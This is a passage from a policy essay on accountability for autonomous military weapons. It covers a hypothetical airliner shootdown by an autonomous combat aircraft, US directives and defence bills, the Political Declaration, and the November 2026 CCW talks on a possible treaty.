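The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Horowitz and Filler show that a military can always name someone who answers for a weapon. Human Rights Watch asks whether a court could convict that person or compensate the victims, and removing a commander from command would not achieve either. Kendall's strict liability comes closer to meeting the group's concern because it removes the need to prove fault, but he leaves legal theorists to work out whom to hold accountable and by what standard. With so many people sharing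 the duty, each could blame another. His proposal for a certifying official may be more useful, since at least one person would have signed for the weapon.

Aircraft certification is an imperfect model, however, because certifiers do not usually have to plan for an enemy who studies the product and tries to make it fail. The official would also have to decide how much a CCA's software could be retrained before it needed a new certificate.

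### If a CCA shot down an airliner

Kendall mentions in his book that an autonomous air-defence system can engage a civilian airliner. Suppose a CCA is patrolling over the sea with permission to attack enemy bombers. An airliner strays off route with a broken transponder (the device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity), and the software classifies it as a bomber. The supervising pilot is busy with four other contacts and does not intervene, so the CCA shoots down the airliner and kills everyone aboard.

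The pilot would be the easiest person to blame, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that he intended to kill civilians. Enemark's account of automation bias also explains how a competent person could miss the error. Whether the commander is to blame depends on what he knew. If he had drawn the patrol area across an open civilian air route, he would be an obvious person to charge. If the area was closed to airliners and the tests had revealed no problem, he may have acted reasonably.

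The accountability gap is widest in that second version, because everyone may have been careful. By Horowitz's reasoning, the commander who decided to use force would still be responsible. By Kendall's, responsibility would lie further up the chain, with a tester who never tried the software on an airliner with a broken transponder, a buyer who accepted a shortened test or a political leader who approved the weapon anyway. The certifying official would have to explain why they certified it. Strict liability could get the families compensation even if nobody was careless, provided that the law let them sue, but it would not give them anyone to punish.

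A human decision to fire does not guarantee accountability either, and autonomy would widen that existing gap. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States later paid compensation without accepting legal liability, and it punished nobody in the crew.

Software can record what it detected and why it fired. Filler thinks commanders could be easier to hold to account with such records than with the memories of people under stress, but warns that a record alone does not establish who is responsible.

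### American policy since Kendall's assurance

Kendall told Breaking Defense in 2024 that American policy was "to have meaningful human control of the application of force" and added, "we're gonna keep that". This overstated the policy. Directive 3000.09 asks only for appropriate human judgement, and Lipton had reported that an American negotiator repeatedly objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" at the UN.

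The existing policy is now in doubt. Duncan reported in late August that officials were still rewriting it on President Trump's orders. Trump instructed them in a memorandum to "account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Horowitz based his assurance that responsibility never goes away on Pentagon policy, so if the new text weakens the old safeguards, it will also weaken that assurance.

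Congress has given itself some oversight through reporting requirements, but these do not stop the Pentagon from changing the rules. Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's review. The notice must be unclassified and identify the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. Earlier acts require a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and annual reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

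The Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The Armed Services Committee approved it in June by 18 to 9, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to Arms Control Today. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would collect data on failures and near misses.

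Several of these provisions would help with accountability. In the airliner case, for instance, investigators could examine the target-selection records and any earlier near misses. But the bill would not require a human to approve each shot, and a means of intervening is of little use to a pilot who has half a second to act. The committee rejected the strictest limits, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy. It also assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an adaptive enemy, though the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

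Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, criticize the draft as dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation," which they blame partly on confusion about what autonomous weapons are. Their complaint has some merit, since detailed rules can quickly become outdated. But a statute would bind the Pentagon in a way that its own directive does not.

The bill has stalled. On 14 July a Senate motion to open debate failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). By mid-October the House had passed its own version, but the Senate version had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The House version separately requires updates to the Pentagon's policy on AI and autonomous weapons, so the two chambers would have to agree on a common text.

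The Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and on 2 December Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo had since set near-term deadlines for establishing it.

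## Can autonomous weapons be limited by law?

Kendall would use the law to punish people whose autonomous weapons break the rules of war, but he doubts the law can keep such weapons from being used. In his book, he says he favours arms control if it is "meaningful and enforceable", but argues that a ban on lethal autonomy could not meet that standard.

### Drawing the line

A ban must define what it forbids, and Kendall does not know how to separate the weapons militaries already use from those critics want to outlaw. He says they can't be sorted into defensive and offensive weapons because most can be both. He also sees no obvious cut-off between degrees of autonomy, since software gets better gradually at detecting targets, inferring an enemy's intentions and planning attacks. A ban on all armed uncrewed systems would not cover aircraft that can fight autonomously with a person aboard.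 It would also prohibit cruise missiles, which he expects no major power to give up.

Horowitz and Kahn made a similar point in their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They describe autonomy as a spectrum and would ask how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and attacking targets, instead of whether it is autonomous. They write that people who use the same term may be picturing anything from a cruise missile that works without GPS to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They also distinguish weapons from software that recommends targets to commanders. By that reasoning, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover targeting software such as Israel's Lavender. But they want better regulation and do not conclude that regulation is hopeless.

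Laws often set a limit on something that varies continuously, as speed limits do. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons does the same for autonomy. Kendall concedes that there is a "sharp boundary" between preparing an attack and pulling the trigger, but he objects to using it as a legal limit because a country could cross it in secret.

### Cheating and inspection

Kendall writes that the trigger in a modern weapon is a switch, which is probably digital and may be far from the weapon, with the human decision arriving over a data link. He has heard nobody object to automating everything except that decision. A country could therefore sign a ban, build weapons that wait for human approval, and include a hidden way for software to close the switch without it. Inspectors would need detailed designs and very intrusive access to catch this. Kendall says that nations would not allow such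 inspections, and that they would be nearly impossible to carry out even if nations did.

He is largely right about this. Inspectors can count missile silos, but two CCAs might look identical and differ only in a few lines of code. An air force could also load the forbidden code after inspectors left.

Alexander Kmentt, Austria's chief negotiator on autonomous weapons, defends a ban with an argument that does not depend on inspections. He conceded to Lipton in 2023 that the UN has had trouble enforcing treaties on how countries wage war. But he said countries still need laws against murder even though someone will always commit it. The comparison is imperfect because police and courts enforce murder laws, and because a country that obeys a weapons ban risks losing a war to one that doesn't.

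Kendall wants to rely on the law of armed conflict, though he accepts that it may be enforced inconsistently. He therefore has little basis for dismissing a ban on autonomous weapons just because its enforcement might also be inconsistent.

Past treaties offer some support to both men. In 1995, parties to the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people before anyone had used them in war. The protocol has no inspection system, but 111 states had joined it by May 2026, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). However, most armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also lacks inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme after joining it. If autonomy matters in combat as much as Kendall believes, governments will be more tempted to cheat than they were over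 lasers.

Rules on how forces use a weapon are easier to check than rules on its design. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area and duration mostly concern use. Investigators may be able to establish where a drone flew and what it hit without seeing its code. An enemy could also infer that a drone does not need permission to fire if it keeps finding new targets after jamming has cut its link. But this evidence would come only after fighting had started, and investigators could not tell from a wrecked truck whether a pilot had approved the shot. A treaty could therefore enforce limits on what autonomous weapons attack much better than rules on who makes the decision.

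### Machines in place of soldiers

Kendall also asks whether a ban would be desirable if it worked. People have handed many unpleasant jobs to machines, and he finds it ridiculous that they still prefer to send humans to kill each other. He recalls that his friend, the late Major General Bob Scales, liked to say that a basic function of infantrymen is to walk down a trail and draw enemy fire. Kendall would rather use cheap uncrewed systems for that.

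A ban on autonomous weapons would still let militaries use machines that cannot shoot to draw enemy fire. Replacing soldiers with machines keeps people out of danger only if the machines fight just each other. Armies usually fight over places where people live, and a country that has lost its drones still has soldiers and civilians within the enemy's reach. The ICRC's rules would allow a good deal of what Kendall wants, since they permit some autonomous attacks on military equipment.

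Kendall's remaining argument is that nobody can stop the technology, because most of it will advance for other reasons and some governments and armed groups will use it whatever the ethical concerns. Kmentt similarly told Lipton that the weapons would soon be cheap and "everywhere", but he concluded that governments should act quickly. A ban does not have to stop the underlying science, since governments outlawed chemical weapons without closing down the chemical industry.

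### The Political Declaration

The United States has preferred voluntary principles to a treaty. In February 2023 the State Department launched the Political Declaration, a non-binding statement on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and issued a revised version that November. Lipton quoted Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary at the department, as saying that American policy statements would encourage steps to avoid "irresponsible, destabilizing, and reckless behavior". Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024.

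It covers military AI of every kind, including weapons. Endorsing states say they will use legal reviews and other measures to keep their systems within international law, and will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses. They also undertake to:

- train users to understand a system's limits and guard against automation bias;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life;
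- reduce unintended bias, and keep design methods and data open to audit by their own defence staff;
- build in ways to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows it.

Much of the declaration resembles Directive 3000.09. The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or require a human to approve an attack, so a country could endorse it and still field a CCA that hunted enemy fighters by itself.

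Campaigners object to substituting voluntary principles for law. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian in November 2026 that autonomous weapons need binding rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The declaration's supporters can reply that it took effect without years of ratification and may improve testing in countries that would never accept a ban. But neither Russia nor China has endorsed it, so it does little to restrain the adversaries Kendall worries about.

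It is unclear how firmly the Trump administration supports the declaration, but the administration has kept the preference for voluntary rules and defended it at the UN in 2026.

### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Many governments and campaigners want a treaty to require meaningful human control. Kendall said such control was American policy in his July 2024 interview with Breaking Defense. But Joshua Dorosin, a State Department official, had objected to the phrase at the UN the year before. He wanted to avoid "vague, overarching terminology", Lipton reported, and his delegation preferred "within a responsible human chain of command". Dorosin also said it would be very difficult for his delegation to accept the word "must". Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, backed the American position and said that while many delegations gave priority to human control, Russia's priorities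 were "somewhat different".

A treaty's wording could affect which aircraft it allows. Suppose a commander sends a CCA to patrol an area with a list of permitted targets, then loses contact with it. She is still part of a responsible chain of command. Whether she has meaningful control is debatable, because she can no longer stop the aircraft and may not be able to predict what its trained software will do. The American wording would allow the limited supervision Kendall described at the Reagan forum more easily than the campaigners' wording.

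Kendall's use of the phrase "meaningful human control" gives some weight to Dorosin's complaint. In the same answer, he said the policy left "a lot of gray space" over how sure a force must be that something is a threat and how confident it must be that it will not kill civilians unnecessarily. If Kendall can endorse meaningful human control while believing that a force with a human in the loop will lose, a treaty would have to spell out what the phrase requires.

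### The UN talks up to September 2026

Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts took over in 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair then worked through successive versions of a "rolling text". Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries in September 2025 that the text was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

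The United States was moving the other way. In the Reuters report *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited diplomats who said that the American position had hardened over six months and that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments for their support. The United States, Russia, India and Turkey all wanted something closer to guidelines.

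The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞, they characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of a weapon and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

This is close to the Pentagon's definition, and it weakens Kendall's claim that nobody can draw a line. Governments with sharply different views of a treaty, including the United States and Russia, agreed on roughly where the line falls. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when a pilot picks out an enemy formation but lets the aircraft time each shot.

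The experts offered much less on limits. They recommended restrictions on the scale of operations, types of target, duration and area, and a means of deactivating the weapon where feasible. They said that people cannot transfer responsibility to machines. Their call for responsible human command and control is closer to Dorosin's wording than to the campaigners'. The ICRC complained in a working paper that the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law and had not agreed on any prohibitions. It said that a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

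### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what the experts should do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year, arguing that negotiators could settle the remaining disagreements along the way. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was due to chair the relevant committee, had suggested a slower timetable in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

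In a working paper of 4 November, the United States proposed a non-binding document, arguing that governments could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and repeated its argument that autonomy can protect civilians. The table compares these proposals with what the conference decided.

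| Proposal or decision | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

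Most governments wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in favor halfway through the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and a Swissinfo report quoted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) put the number at nearly 100. The CCW has 128 parties.

On 29 October, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. This larger figure is a poorer guide to support for binding law, because the resolution called for negotiations on an "instrument", which need not be a treaty. At the conference, Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany were among those who preferred a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian report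 that Bot Mutiny summarised.

The same report listed China among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or were willing to consider one. This is evidence against Kendall's prediction that America's adversaries would not be troubled by ethical limits. The evidence is mild because arms-control advocates had told Lipton in 2023 that China wanted to define any limit so narrowly that it would have little practical effect.

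Russia caused most of the procedural trouble, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The Guardian described "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics" from the first day, and diplomats told the paper that Russia was filibustering while American delegates sought wording that everyone could accept. CCW decisions require consensus, so Russia could block any text alone.

Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that advocates a treaty, gives the most detailed account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). According to Løvold, supporters of a treaty first gave up a straightforward protocol, then a presumption that the result would be a protocol. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft said only that states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly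 objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The conference ended shortly before five.

The two o'clock draft no longer promised binding rules, which both the United States and Russia had opposed. This was a bigger loss for supporters of a treaty than the later swap of "negotiate" for "elaborate", which attracted a lot of attention. Under the adopted decision, the experts will draft an instrument and recommend in 2028 whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also requires consensus. The decision is still a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument.

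Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (AP via ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed it as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" but saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

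The experts meet again on 1 March 2027. Løvold thinks governments that want a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW, in a forum where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Docherty says negotiators can finish a treaty within 15 months.

A treaty made that way would bind only the countries that joined. 日本時事新聞 argues that Japan could accept limits that neighbours such as China, Russia and North Korea did not. The mine ban shows that such a treaty can influence countries outside it, but can also lose members. The United States never joined, but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states joined, then withdrew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine because they thought they might need the mines to defend themselves.
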